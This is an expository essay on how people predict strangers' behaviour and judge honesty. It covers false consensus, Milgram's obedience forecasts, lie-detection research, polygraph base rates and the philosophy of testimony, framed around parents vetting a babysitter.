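In 1989, the psychologist Robyn Dawes worked out precisely how much a person's own choice should affect her forecast of a stranger's. Suppose that people can choose A or B, and that someone has no idea what share of them, p, choose A. Her prior for p is uniform, like the newcomers' Beta(1, 1), so she gives a stranger a 1/2 chance of choosing A. She then considers what she would do and finds that she would choose A.

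If p were known, the chance of one person choosing A would be p, and the chance of two people both choosing it would be p². Averaged over all the possible values of p, these come to 1/2 and 1/3. The chance that the stranger chooses A, given that she does, is therefore

(1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

The formula from the babysitter example gives the same answer, with a = b = 1 and her own choice as the one observation. Someone who would choose B should put the stranger's chance of choosing A at 1/3. The two people disagree, but both have reasoned correctly from their evidence. Dawes (1999) complained that researchers call this inference a "false consensus effect" only when the single observation is of oneself.

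The figure of 2/3 depends on the prior for the share of people who would choose A. This prior can also reflect how alike one expects people to be.

| Belief about the share choosing A | Prior | Before considering own choice | After finding that one would choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone or nearly no one | Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| No idea | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Close to half | Beta(50, 50) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

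The first row corresponds to Hyslop's copper example. Someone who is sure that people are all alike in some respect, but doesn't know what they are like in that respect, can learn almost everything about it from one case. In the last row, people are known to differ, and she learns almost nothing from one more case. Her own choice is a relevant sample only if she is a typical draw from the same population as the stranger. All three rows assume that this exchangeability condition holds.

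### Do people project too much?

Projection means assuming that another person or system would make the same choice as oneself. In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) gave each of 320 Stanford students one of four stories that ended in a choice. The students estimated how many of their peers would choose each option, then said which they would choose themselves.

| Option | Students who chose it | Estimate by those who chose it | Estimate by those who did not |
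|---|---|---|---|
| Let a supermarket use one's filmed comments in an advertisement | 66% | 76% | 57% |
| Write a term paper alone rather than in a group | 80% | 67% | 46% |
| Pay a speeding fine rather than contest it | 46% | 72% | 52% |
| Vote for cutting back the space programme | 40% | 48% | 39% |

In every story, students thought an option was more common if they had chosen it. They could still underestimate how common it was. For example, 80% preferred to write alone, but those students put the figure at only 67%. In a second study, 80 students described themselves on 34 usable items, including habits, fears and political expectations. On 32 of them, students again thought an answer was more common if it was their own.

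Ross and colleagues also asked the students to describe the typical person who would choose each option. The students drew stronger conclusions about the character of people who chose differently from themselves. For example, a parent who would never leave a sleeping child alone for five minutes may think a babysitter who does so is careless, while a parent who does it regularly may draw no conclusion about the babysitter.

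Across the four stories, the two groups' estimates differed by 17 percentage points on average. A uniform prior would justify a difference of 33 points, so these students could have projected considerably more without making a mistake. With a prior of Beta(a, b), the justified difference is 1/(a + b + 1), so 17 points is right for someone whose prior knowledge is equivalent to about five observations. In a further experiment, the researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT". Short and Riggs (2016) cite the results in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*. Students who agreed thought that 60% of other students would agree, and those who refused thought that 27% would. The difference is 33 points, almost exactly what a uniform prior justifies.

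The size of these gaps therefore doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly. A better test is to give people other information and see whether they rely less on themselves. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, asked 122 students to estimate how many people would agree with each of 40 statements from a personality test. They warned some students about the bias, showed some the correct figure after every estimate, and did both for others. Neither warnings nor feedback, alone or together, significantly reduced the bias. In another experiment, students learned that 20 randomly chosen people had all given the same answer. Starting from a uniform prior, a student who agreed with the 20 should estimate that 96% of people would give that answer, and one who disagreed should estimate 91%. The researchers found that the students still gave their own answers too much weight.

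People seem to project their own answers onto others partly because they don't notice that others understand the question differently. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports a larger false consensus effect for items that leave more room for interpretation. Parents wondering whether a babysitter will "keep an eye on" their child, for example, may have closer supervision in mind than she does.

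Projecting, or assuming that others will act as you would, usually beats guessing, because most people are in the majority most of the time. Suppose a share p of people would behave honestly, and everyone predicts that a stranger will do as they would. A prediction is correct when the predictor and the stranger are both honest or both dishonest, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 58% when p is 0.7 and about 90% when p is 0.95. Someone who knew that 95% of people are honest, and always predicted honesty, would be right 95% of the time. Stephen Hoch argued in 1987 that projecting can make predictions more accurate, and he found that many people would have predicted others' attitudes better if they had projected more. Krueger and Clement use his argument to explain why people who project tend to rank opinions by popularity more accurately than people who don't.

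Individual accuracy varies widely around these averages. When 95% of people are honest, an honest person who assumes strangers are like them is right about 95% of them, while a dishonest person who does the same is right about 5%. Pelham notes that false consensus effects are much stronger for people in the minority, since someone in a 99.9% majority has almost no room to overestimate its size.

The economists Jeffrey Butler, Paola Giuliano and Luigi Guiso found the same pattern in trust games. In *Trust, Values, and False Consensus* (2015), more trustworthy participants expected more trustworthiness from the same pool of partners, and the difference persisted after several rounds of play. The resulting mistakes cost participants about a fifth of their earnings on average. In *The Right Amount of Trust* (2016), they compared people's trust with their incomes and found that those with moderately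 high trust earned the most. They suggest that very trusting people are cheated too often and that suspicious people miss good opportunities.

Projection alone can't explain how people predict strangers' behaviour. If everyone expected strangers to behave as they would themselves, the average forecast would equal the average behaviour, but in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiments it was far lower. In Molnar and Heintz's study, participants' predictions correlated with their own choices, but participants also underestimated how prosocial other people were. People must therefore be relying on something besides their own choices, probably a belief that others are more selfish than they are themselves.

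### The obedience that nobody predicted

The best-known failure to predict other people's behavior comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), 40 men aged 20 to 50 thought they were taking part in research on memory. Each was told to give an electric shock to a man strapped into a chair in the next room whenever that man made a mistake, and to increase the shock by 15 volts each time. The man in the chair was an accomplice and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he fell silent. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue, up to four times and more firmly each time.

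Milgram described the procedure to 14 psychology students and asked them how 100 Americans would behave. Their forecasts of how many would continue to the maximum of 450 volts ranged from 0 to 3, with an average of 1.2. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65%) continued to the end, and none stopped before 300 volts. Many sweated, trembled and stuttered as they continued. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram adds that psychiatrists and middle-class adults, among others, also predicted that virtually everyone would refuse.

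The 65% figure is for one version of the experiment. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined data from 21 versions, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6% obeyed fully. Obedience varied with aspects of the procedure such as how close the participant was to the victim and how firmly the experimenter gave orders. The forecasters' predictions would have been far too optimistic even for the average version.

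Most of the forecasters would presumably have obeyed at about the same rate as everyone else. Their minds worked like those of the men in Milgram's experiment, but using their own minds as a guide led them to the wrong prediction. In *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2017) found that people are at least as wrong about themselves. They showed 564 Poles a presentation about the experiment and asked them when the average person would stop and when they themselves would.

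| Participants | Last switch pressed by the average person | Last switch pressed by oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Had not heard of the experiment | 161 volts | 94 volts |
| Had heard of the experiment | 203 volts | 111 volts |

People who had heard of Milgram's experiment expected more obedience from others, but not significantly more from themselves. This is the reverse of false consensus. If one's own choice is evidence about what other people would do, then their choices are also evidence about what one would do oneself, and these participants ignored that evidence. Parents who are certain they would never lose their temper with a screaming child may likewise be ignoring that other parents do, and they may make the same mistake about the babysitter.

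### What the errors reveal

In *Against simulation* (2005), the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe uses consistent errors in how people judge other minds as evidence that people don't really simulate one another. Her first example is a rubber ring that leaves the end of a spiral waterslide. Many people expect it to keep curving through the air, though it flies straight ahead until gravity brings it down. Someone who tested a scale model of the slide might misread the result, but would be as likely to err in one direction as in the other. When people all err in the same direction, they are probably applying a false theory.

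Saxe argues that predictions about minds go wrong in this way too. In one experiment she cites, a child and an adult watch someone take a bead from a dish of red and green beads and hide it in a bag. Only the child knows that the bead is green. If four-year-olds simulated the adult, they should say either that the adult doesn't know the colour or, if they failed to set aside their own knowledge, that the adult thinks it is green. Most say the adult thinks it is red. They seem to follow a rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

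Adults make a similar mistake about selfishness. The psychologists Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage. People claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good, but predicted that their spouses would claim more of the good and less of the bad. They could have predicted correctly by assuming their spouses would answer as they had. Their mistake closely resembles the belief in other people's selfishness that the trust games suggested.

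Simulationists usually blame errors on what goes into the simulation. Saxe accepts that this explains some errors well. For example, people often assume that others share their knowledge, as one would expect if they had failed to set that knowledge aside. But she objects that in other cases simulationists have to explain why the inputs are wrong in one particular way.

Short and Riggs try to provide that explanation. The students who made forecasts for Milgram were sitting calmly and thinking about a description, while the men in the experiment had a stern man in a technician's coat telling them to continue. The forecasters left the pressure to conform out of their simulation because they weren't feeling it. Observers who watched through one-way glass weren't under pressure either, and they were just as astonished. Short and Riggs also cite false consensus, the mistake of believing that others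 are more like oneself than they are, as support for their view, since a simulator would be expected to make that mistake.

I find their account of Milgram convincing, and it explains why the error went in one direction. It's harder to apply to the married couples. If a wife shares out the credit fairly and then simulates being her husband, she should predict that he will do the same, unless she starts from the belief that he is more selfish than she is. That belief is a piece of theory. Many researchers now accept a hybrid view, in which people use a theory to decide what to put into the simulation and how far to adjust the result.

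Evidence from the brain also fits a hybrid account. Mirror neurons, discovered in monkeys, fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so, and some researchers took them to be the mechanism of simulation. Simulation has good support for certain emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work showing that people with Huntington's disease, which can damage the capacity for disgust, also have trouble recognising disgust in faces, although they can still recognise it from other visual cues. The evidence is weaker for beliefs. Saxe points out that thinking about what others believe engages different brain regions from the mirror system, and that two-year-olds can reason about desires that differ from their own at least a year before they can do the same with beliefs. Toddlers have beliefs as well as desires, so if having a mental state were enough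 to simulate it, we would not expect this delay.

Whichever view is right, asking more people won't correct an error that everyone shares. Milgram's 14 students largely agreed with one another. A couple may ask six friends whether a tired nineteen-year-old will stay patient through four hours of screaming and get six confident answers, all from well-rested people. A friend who has recently spent such an evening is probably a better guide.

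### When minds differ

Milgram's forecasters had minds similar to the participants' but were in a different situation. Simulation can also fail because the minds themselves differ. Psychologists long attributed difficulties between autistic and non-autistic people to a deficit in autistic people. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that each group struggles to understand the other, and called this the "double empathy problem". Non-autistic people's difficulty is not usually described as a disorder because they are the majority.

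Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested one implication of this in 2020 by having 72 adults pass a story along in chains of eight. Chains of only autistic people preserved the story about as well as chains of only non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more of the detail. Milton's argument would predict this, but with only nine chains, a few forgetful people could have made a large difference.

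In 2025, Crompton and colleagues published a much larger test with 311 people. This time the autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains all passed on information equally well. The result still counts against the old idea that autistic people have a general deficit in communication, but it removes the main experimental support for the claim that information gets lost when autistic and non-autistic people talk to each other. Participants did tend to prefer interacting with people from their own group.

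The larger study doesn't refute everything Milton said, because people can repeat a story accurately without knowing what its teller intends, and trust depends on predicting intentions. In a 2016 experiment by Rosanna Edey and colleagues, autistic and non-autistic people moved two triangles around to act out mental states such as coaxing or mocking. Non-autistic viewers were worse at identifying the mental state when an autistic person had made the animation. This is some evidence that non-autistic people read autistic people less well, but an experiment with triangles doesn't establish how large the problem is in ordinary life. Feeling at ease with someone similar may also be misleading, since the people in Crompton's larger study enjoyed some conversations more without communicating any better in them.

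Psychopathy is a more serious exception because it affects the feelings the couple is counting on. People with strong psychopathic traits feel little guilt and are not much troubled by other people's distress. Estimates vary with the method, but perhaps one adult in a hundred meets the usual clinical threshold. The psychologist James Blair and colleagues (1997) measured how much prisoners sweated while looking at pictures. Those with psychopathy reacted less than other prisoners to pictures of people in distress, but similarly to threatening pictures.

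When the couple imagines hearing the child cry, they feel distressed and imagine going upstairs because of it. If they use this simulation to predict someone who hears the same cry and feels nothing, they will be wrong about why she would go upstairs, and may also be wrong about whether she goes, even though the simulation has the right inputs. Learning more about her beliefs wouldn't help. They would have to know that her emotional response differs from theirs, and they can't learn that from their own minds.

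This is why simulation is poor at finding the exceptions. Suppose one babysitter in a hundred lacks the ordinary response to a crying child. The couple's simulation predicts kindness from all hundred, so running it leaves the chance that this babysitter is the exception at one in a hundred. That may be acceptable for many purposes, but not for parents who need to be 99.9% sure, unless something else would keep such a babysitter from doing harm.

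Modeling another person's mind can be harder for one side than the other. Lindsay Drayton and colleagues (2018) found that prisoners with strong psychopathic traits were less likely to take another person's perspective automatically, but could do it when the task required it. Such a person can work out what a worried parent hopes to hear without sharing the parent's feelings, while the parent assumes that they both feel the same way. The parent can still predict that the person would rather not be caught. Most people with psychopathic traits want money, comfort and freedom as much as anyone else does, and the parent can easily simulate those goals.

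## Whether honesty can be read, and why people are believed anyway

Most parents would say they use the ten-minute chat to spot the rare babysitter their simulation would miss. They ask her whether she has ever left a child alone in the house, and they watch her as she says no. If liars give themselves away, the parents can learn something from the chat that they couldn't get from their prior or their simulation.

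### Spotting a lie

Most people believe that liars give themselves away. A team led by the psychologist Charles Bond asked 4,840 people in 75 countries how they can tell when someone is lying. According to Graham's *Deception detection research*, a review written for philosophers, 64% said liars avoid eye contact and 28% said they are nervous. Fewer than 1% mentioned looking for a motive.

Researchers test whether people can detect lies by recording speakers who tell truths and lies, usually half of each, and asking others to say which are which. Guessing would be right half the time. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents on such experiments, with 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

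Little changed these figures. The best of 292 groups of judges averaged 73%, and Bond and DePaulo think such high scores were probably luck, since they came from small samples. Police officers, psychiatrists and others who deal with liars at work did no better than other people who judged the same statements. Seeing the speaker's face helped little. Judges who could see the speaker but not hear her were right 50.5% of the time, and people who read a transcript did about as well as people who watched with the sound on.

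Suppose the parents think there is a 5% chance that the babysitter is lying about never having left a child alone. A judge of average ability suspects 47% of liars and 39% of honest people, and so is only about 1.2 times (47/39) as likely to suspect the babysitter if she is lying as if she is honest. If the parents are average judges, suspecting her should raise their estimate from 5% to about 6%, and believing her should lower it to a little over 4%. Bond and DePaulo point out that more than half of the effects studied in social psychology are smaller than this one, but an effect that shows up reliably across thousands of judgements can still be almost useless for making a single judgement.

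Judges might fail to spot lies because they look for the wrong signs or because liars show few signs. Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested both explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* and found more support for the second. An earlier review by DePaulo and colleagues found that eye contact, the most popular sign, had nothing to do with lying. Graham reports that the communication researcher Timothy Levine thinks a higher voice and wider pupils may be real signs, though very weak ones. Height is a much better guide to sex than pitch is to lying, and even so, the taller of two people isn't always the man. These results count against the common claim that people, unlike AI systems, give off hard-to-fake signs when they lie.

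Levine (2018) notes that websites sell courses in reading such signs. Graham summarizes the research on training as showing that it helps moderately at best.

### Would a frightened liar be easier to catch?

One objection is that most of these people lied because an experimenter told them to, and nothing happened to them if they failed. A babysitter hiding something from a child's parents has much more at stake, and her fear might show.

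Bond and DePaulo found some support for this. In 20 studies that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, judges found it slightly easier to tell lies from truths when speakers were motivated. But the advantage disappeared when Bond and DePaulo compared all the studies with motivated speakers to all those without. Motivated speakers did look less honest. On silent video, judges believed 47% of them, compared with 54% of unmotivated speakers. The difference seems to come from wanting to be believed rather than from lying, so an honest babysitter may look shifty because she badly needs the job.

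Levine tried to set up an experiment in which people would choose for themselves whether to lie. He paired each student with a teammate who was secretly working for him, for a trivia quiz that paid five or ten dollars per correct answer. Partway through, the experimenter rushed off to take an emergency call and left the answers behind in a folder. The teammate suggested looking. Afterwards, another experimenter interviewed the student on camera and asked about cheating.

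Of the first 126 students, 30 cheated, and 18 of those denied it. They had cheated a federally funded study for money, so they had reason to worry about getting caught. Levine also persuaded seven students who had not cheated to record false confessions. He then showed 27 of the interviews to 127 other students.

| What the student said | Judges who were right |
|---|---|
| Denied cheating, truthfully | 56% |
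| Denied cheating, falsely | 53% |
| Confessed to cheating, truthfully | 95% |
| Confessed to cheating, falsely | 12% |

The judges could barely tell a guilty denial from an innocent one. They believed almost every confession, presumably because people rarely confess to something they haven't done. This inference from motives is sensible, and it would always have been right in the original interviews because nobody there confessed falsely.

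Cheating at a quiz is a minor offence, but other researchers have used recordings of suspects in real police interviews, where the stakes were much higher, and Graham reports that judges did little better with those. The objection that the stakes were too low therefore looks weak. Bond and DePaulo raise a more serious concern, that judges had to decide on the spot, without knowing the speaker's motives or looking for other evidence. The experiments also required lies from people who might rarely lie. They are a good test of whether people can detect dishonesty from a speaker's manner, but provide little evidence about whether people can discover it by investigating.

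People can do much better with the right questions. In 2006 Maria Hartwig and colleagues trained Swedish police recruits to ask for a suspect's full story before revealing what evidence they had. Guilty suspects often contradicted evidence they didn't know about. The trained recruits judged about 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the untrained ones. Parents can use the same method by speaking to the babysitter's last employer before asking her why she left.

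### Honest faces

People start judging a stranger before she speaks. Todorov, Olivola and colleagues (2015) report that seeing a face for 34 milliseconds is enough to form an impression, and that looking for longer than 200 milliseconds doesn't change it. People also tend to agree about which faces look trustworthy, which may make them more confident than they should be. Rule (2013) describes an experiment where students' faces gave no indication of whether they had cheated, although raters largely agreed with one another.

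*Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, by Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, combines the research in two meta-analyses. One tested whether people with trustworthy-looking faces were more trustworthy, and the other whether individual observers did better than chance. They found modest accuracy overall but thought it unlikely to be of practical use. They also criticised the field's reporting standards and questioned how far its results would generalise.

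Even the modest accuracy may not come from the faces themselves. Over and Cook object that these studies mix up the shape of a face with what its owner is doing, such as smiling, tilting the head or looking at the camera. If a hostile person scowls in a photograph, observers who avoid him are responding to his behaviour. The distinction matters because people can briefly change their expressions, while the shape of a face doesn't change with its owner's intentions. People rely on faces regardless. Sutherland and Young (2022) cite evidence that how trustworthy someone looks predicts consumers' choices and decisions about online loans.

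Manner varies between people in a similar way. In a later analysis of lie-detection experiments, described in Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo found that judges believed liars who seemed credible more often than truth-tellers who didn't. Levine found that people seem honest when they are confident, friendly and engaged, and dishonest when they fidget, hesitate and sound unsure. By choosing speakers whose manner matched or contradicted whether they were telling the truth, he could make the same kind of judge look very good or very bad at detecting lies.

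The swindler Bernie Madoff had an honest manner and fooled professional investors for years. Amanda Knox, who lacked such a manner, spent about four years in an Italian prison for a murder before the country's highest court exonerated her. Graham adds that people who find they are easily believed may lie more often, while those who blush and stammer learn not to try. If so, the liars parents meet will tend to be the ones who are hard to notice.

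A few people are very bad liars, and Levine's judges caught all of them. So a babysitter who can't finish her sentence without laughing is probably lying, but a calm answer is little evidence of honesty.

### Sincere people who are wrong about themselves

Even if the babysitter is honest, her answers may be wrong. If the parents ask why she lost patience with a child last summer, she may tell them what she believes and still be mistaken about the cause.

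In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own judgements. In one of their experiments, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked about it.

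Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by asking what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as an outsider would. In several experiments, outsiders who only heard about the situation gave explanations similar to those of the people who had been in it. If that is right, the parents may learn less than they expect by asking the babysitter for her reasons, because she may be giving them the same guess they would have made by imagining themselves in her place.

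Some psychologists doubt that the stocking experiment shows this. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers probably compared the pairs from left to right and tended to favour the latest one when they saw no difference. Position would then have affected only the order of the comparisons, and a shopper could truthfully say that she had not chosen the stockings because they were on the right. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people are often correct about their reasons when the cause is obvious, as when someone goes upstairs because a child is screaming.

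In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested how people explain their own choices by showing 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asking which woman was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the woman they had rejected had. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers found no clear differences between these explanations and explanations of real choices in how emotional, specific or certain they were.

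Some participants were probably too polite to accuse the experimenter of a mistake. But when the researchers asked people who had noticed nothing whether they would notice such a swap, 84% said they would. Others may not have cared which photograph they had. Most people do care about moral questions, though, and in 2012 Hall and colleagues secretly reversed people's answers to a questionnaire about them. Of the 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed answers, and many went on to argue for the opposite of what they had originally said.

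These experiments used trickery to create the mismatch between choice and explanation, so they show that people can sincerely explain choices they never made, but not that they usually do. Still, they give us less reason to assume that a sincere statement is true. The people whom Grzyb and Dolinski asked about Milgram's experiment were presumably sincere when they said they would stop at about 100 volts. A babysitter who promises that she would never lose her temper can be just as sincere, and the parents would have no lie to detect even if she turned out to be wrong.

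### Ten spies among ten thousand

Some employers have hoped that a machine could detect lies that people miss. The polygraph records heart rate and other bodily changes while an examiner asks questions and looks for stronger reactions as signs of lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for the US government, which was using the test to look for spies at its nuclear weapons laboratories.

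The Council's committee concluded that when people are asked about a specific incident, such as a theft, the polygraph distinguishes liars from truth-tellers much better than chance but far from perfectly. In most of the studies, people lied about mock crimes and faced no serious consequences, and the committee thought the published figures almost certainly overstated the polygraph's accuracy in ordinary use. Fear of failing the test can produce the same reactions as lying, and a trained spy may be able to control those reactions.

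The committee then assumed a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, which was higher than the evidence justified. An index of 0.90 means that if one spy and one loyal employee took the test, the spy would look more deceptive 90% of the time. In the committee's example, an agency gives this test to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The agency can set a low threshold for failing, to catch most of the spies, or a high one, to avoid accusing loyal staff.

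| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |

With the low threshold, 80% of spies fail and 16% of loyal employees do, so a spy is five times as likely to fail. There are 999 loyal employees for every spy. Failing therefore multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by five, from 1:999 to 5:999, and someone who fails is still almost certainly loyal.

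If the agency used the same test on a group of suspects, half of whom were guilty, failing would raise the odds of guilt from even to 5 to 1, so about 83% of those who failed would be guilty. The test is equally accurate in both cases, and only the base rate has changed.

The high threshold gives the right answer for more than 99.5% of employees but misses eight of the ten spies. An agency that passed everyone without testing them would be right in 99.9% of cases. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of any test for something rare, and the same arithmetic applies to attempts to detect dishonesty from an AI's internal states.

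Doctors sometimes screen for uncommon diseases with imperfect tests, but they can follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The committee noted that the polygraph had no such follow-up and concluded that it was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. In October 2006 the Department of Energy stopped using it for general screening (Cumming, 2007, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*).

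Parents trying to identify the one babysitter in a thousand who would hurt a child have the same problem, with a much weaker test. A bad feeling of average accuracy would raise the estimated risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.2 in 1,000. They might reasonably act on it anyway if another babysitter is available, since turning someone down is a small inconvenience to them and the possible harm is enormous. But almost everyone they turn down for that reason would be harmless.

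The committee did think that polygraph screening might deter spies and encourage people to confess, because many believe it works. Graham suggests that the belief in shifty eyes may survive for a similar reason, since people who expect their own faces to give them away may lie less.

### The truth default

Levine uses truth-default theory to explain why people go on believing one another even though they are so bad at spotting lies. According to the theory, people usually accept what others say without considering whether it is true. They become suspicious only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive for lying, a statement that contradicts what they know, a warning from someone else or a manner that seems dishonest.

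This sounds gullible, but it works well if most statements are honest. Suppose a share h of statements is true. Someone who believes everything is right h of the time. Someone who judges each statement with the average ability that Bond and DePaulo found is right 0.61h + 0.47(1 − h) of the time. Believing everything is better whenever

h > 0.47 / 0.86,

which is about 55%. If 95% of statements are true, the believer is right 95% of the time and the careful judge about 60%, because the judge keeps rejecting the truth.

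Graham estimates that about 500 students have taken part in Levine's cheating experiments. Roughly 335 truthfully denied cheating, 55 confessed and 110 lied. Someone who believed them all would have been right 78% of the time, compared with about 54% for judges who saw only the videos.

However, this comparison counts every mistake equally. Under Coleman's rule, parents who stand to lose far more than they gain would not be satisfied with 78%, or even 95%. Studying her face still wouldn't help them much, so they would do better to look for other evidence or reduce what they could lose.

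To measure how often people lie outside the laboratory, DePaulo and colleagues in 1996 asked 77 college students and 70 other adults to write down every lie they told for a week. The students reported about two lies a day, or one in every three social interactions. The other adults reported about one a day, or one in every five interactions. Participants considered most of their lies unimportant. About twice as many lies served the liar's interests as served someone else's, but people usually lied to gain affection or respect rather than money.

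People vary widely around these averages. When Kim Serota and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults in 2010, respondents reported an average of 1.65 lies in the past 24 hours. But about 60% of respondents reported none, and about 5% told half of all the lies. Levine and his collaborators found the same pattern of a few prolific liars in Britain, South Korea and Japan, and in their reanalysis of DePaulo's diaries.

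These surveys probably underestimate lying, because prolific liars might also lie to researchers, and others may forget small lies or leave them out. But in a 2014 study that combined diaries with laboratory tests, Halevy and colleagues found that people who lied were generally willing to say so, which makes it less likely that dishonest answers explain the whole pattern.

Some people lie much more than others, so catching a babysitter in one serious lie should worry the parents more than it would if everyone lied once or twice a day. Similarly, one bad evening is more worrying when babysitters vary a lot.

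People do eventually discover some of these lies. Hee Sun Park and colleagues (2002) asked 202 American students how they had discovered a lie they had been told. The most common answers were information from a third party (32%), a combination of methods (31%), physical evidence (18%) and a confession (14%). Only 2% mentioned the liar's behaviour, and most had learned the truth hours, days or months later. The students could report only lies they had discovered, so the study can't show what share of lies goes undiscovered. But if people often detected lies from the liar's behaviour, far more students should have mentioned it. Jaume Masip and Carmen Herrero later found similar results among Spanish police officers and other adults. Both groups also said that the way to detect lies was to watch for behavioural signs, even though they had rarely discovered lies that way themselves.

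### Does a stranger's word need checking?

Levine's theory describes how people come to believe one another, but it doesn't address whether they should. Philosophers have argued about this for more than 250 years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a traveller who asks a stranger for directions. The traveller knows nothing special about the stranger, who has no professional duty to be accurate. What, if anything, justifies the traveller in believing the answer?

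David Hume argued in 1748 that people are justified in believing a witness because they have found that witnesses usually tell the truth, much as they are justified in expecting fire when they see smoke. A careful person believes some witnesses less than others, depending on how reliable similar witnesses have been, which is very close to forming a prior from a reference class. Philosophers call Hume's view reductionism because it reduces the case for believing people to ordinary observation, memory and inference.

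Thomas Reid objected in 1764 that people believe others long before they have gathered any such evidence. He thought nature had given humans a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what they hear. If belief came from experience, he argued, it would be weakest in small children and grow stronger with age. But children believe almost anything, and experience makes them more cautious. Reid seems right about where the tendency to believe others comes from, and Levine's theory could be seen as a modern version of his. But a tendency can be natural without being justified, so a follower of Hume could accept Reid's point about children and still insist that adults need evidence.

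C. A. J. Coady, whose 1992 book revived the debate, attacked the evidence Hume relied on, which was our experience of witnesses. If Hume means what one person has observed, there is little evidence, because nobody has personally checked more than a tiny fraction of what others have told them. Most people have only other people's word for their own date of birth. If he means the experience of humanity, the argument is circular, because each of us knows about that mostly from what others say. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady concluded that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, in many ways like perception and memory.

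Coady's argument is strongest against the claim that personal observation can justify all testimony at once, and weaker against more limited claims. A traveller who has followed a hundred strangers' directions and usually arrived has good first-hand evidence that strangers' directions are reliable, but much less evidence about whether strangers tell the truth when they ask him for money.

Tyler Burge (1993) defended a default entitlement to believe in a different way. He argued that an intelligible statement presumably comes from a rational source, and that reason's function is to present the truth. The hearer may therefore accept the statement unless there are stronger reasons for doubt. But a liar can be rational too. Burge replied that lying goes against reason's function even when it serves the liar's interests. Even if so, the hearer will still want to know how often people lie in the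 circumstances, and Hume thought we had to learn that sort of thing from experience.

Elizabeth Fricker rejected the default. In *Against Gullibility* (1994), she argued that hearers must monitor a speaker for signs that she is insincere or doesn't know what she is talking about. Graham reconstructs the part of her argument that concerns lying roughly as follows:

1. Lying is common.
2. Liars usually know that they are breaking a rule, so they feel guilty and fear discovery.
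3. These feelings usually show in their behaviour.
4. Ordinary hearers can pick up the signs, often without thinking about it.
5. Hearers who don't use this ability will be deceived too often.

If the argument works, it also answers Coady, because a hearer who can perceive a speaker's sincerity has a reason to believe her that doesn't depend on anyone else's word.

The lie-detection experiments cast doubt on most of these steps. Serious lies are fairly rare, most lies cause little guilt, and people can hardly detect them from behaviour. *Against Credibility* (Shieber, 2012) argued that the monitoring requirement is therefore incompatible with the evidence about how speakers and hearers interact. If knowledge from testimony requires an ability that people lack, almost nobody knows anything that a stranger has told them. It seems more reasonable to give up the requirement than to conclude that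 the traveller never knows the way to the station.

Fricker replied in 2016 that failures in a laboratory need not carry over to ordinary life. Levine's experiments and the police interviews make that hard to defend for facial expressions and fidgeting. Fricker's better reply is that hearers can also consider whether a statement is plausible, whether the speaker has a reason to lie, what her role is and whether she has been honest before. A shop assistant, for example, has little reason to lie about whether a shoe is in stock. Most lie-detection experiments remove this kind of information, so they can't show that people use it badly. Levine's judges used it when they believed confessions, and Hartwig's police recruits did well once they could compare a story with the evidence.

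Graham accepts that such information can justify belief but doubts that it rescues Fricker's original argument. Much of it comes from other people, so Coady's circularity problem returns, and the information isn't available in every conversation. These are serious problems for a theory of where all justification comes from, but they matter less to parents, who don't mind if their reason for believing the babysitter comes partly from a neighbour, as long as the neighbour is reliable.

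Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, raises the difficulty that monitoring may be unnecessary if the only goal is for people to have mostly true beliefs, because hearers can achieve that without it. Michaelian (2013) similarly thinks that communication is reliable mainly because most of it is honest, and that hearers' vigilance adds only a little by filtering out some of the lies.

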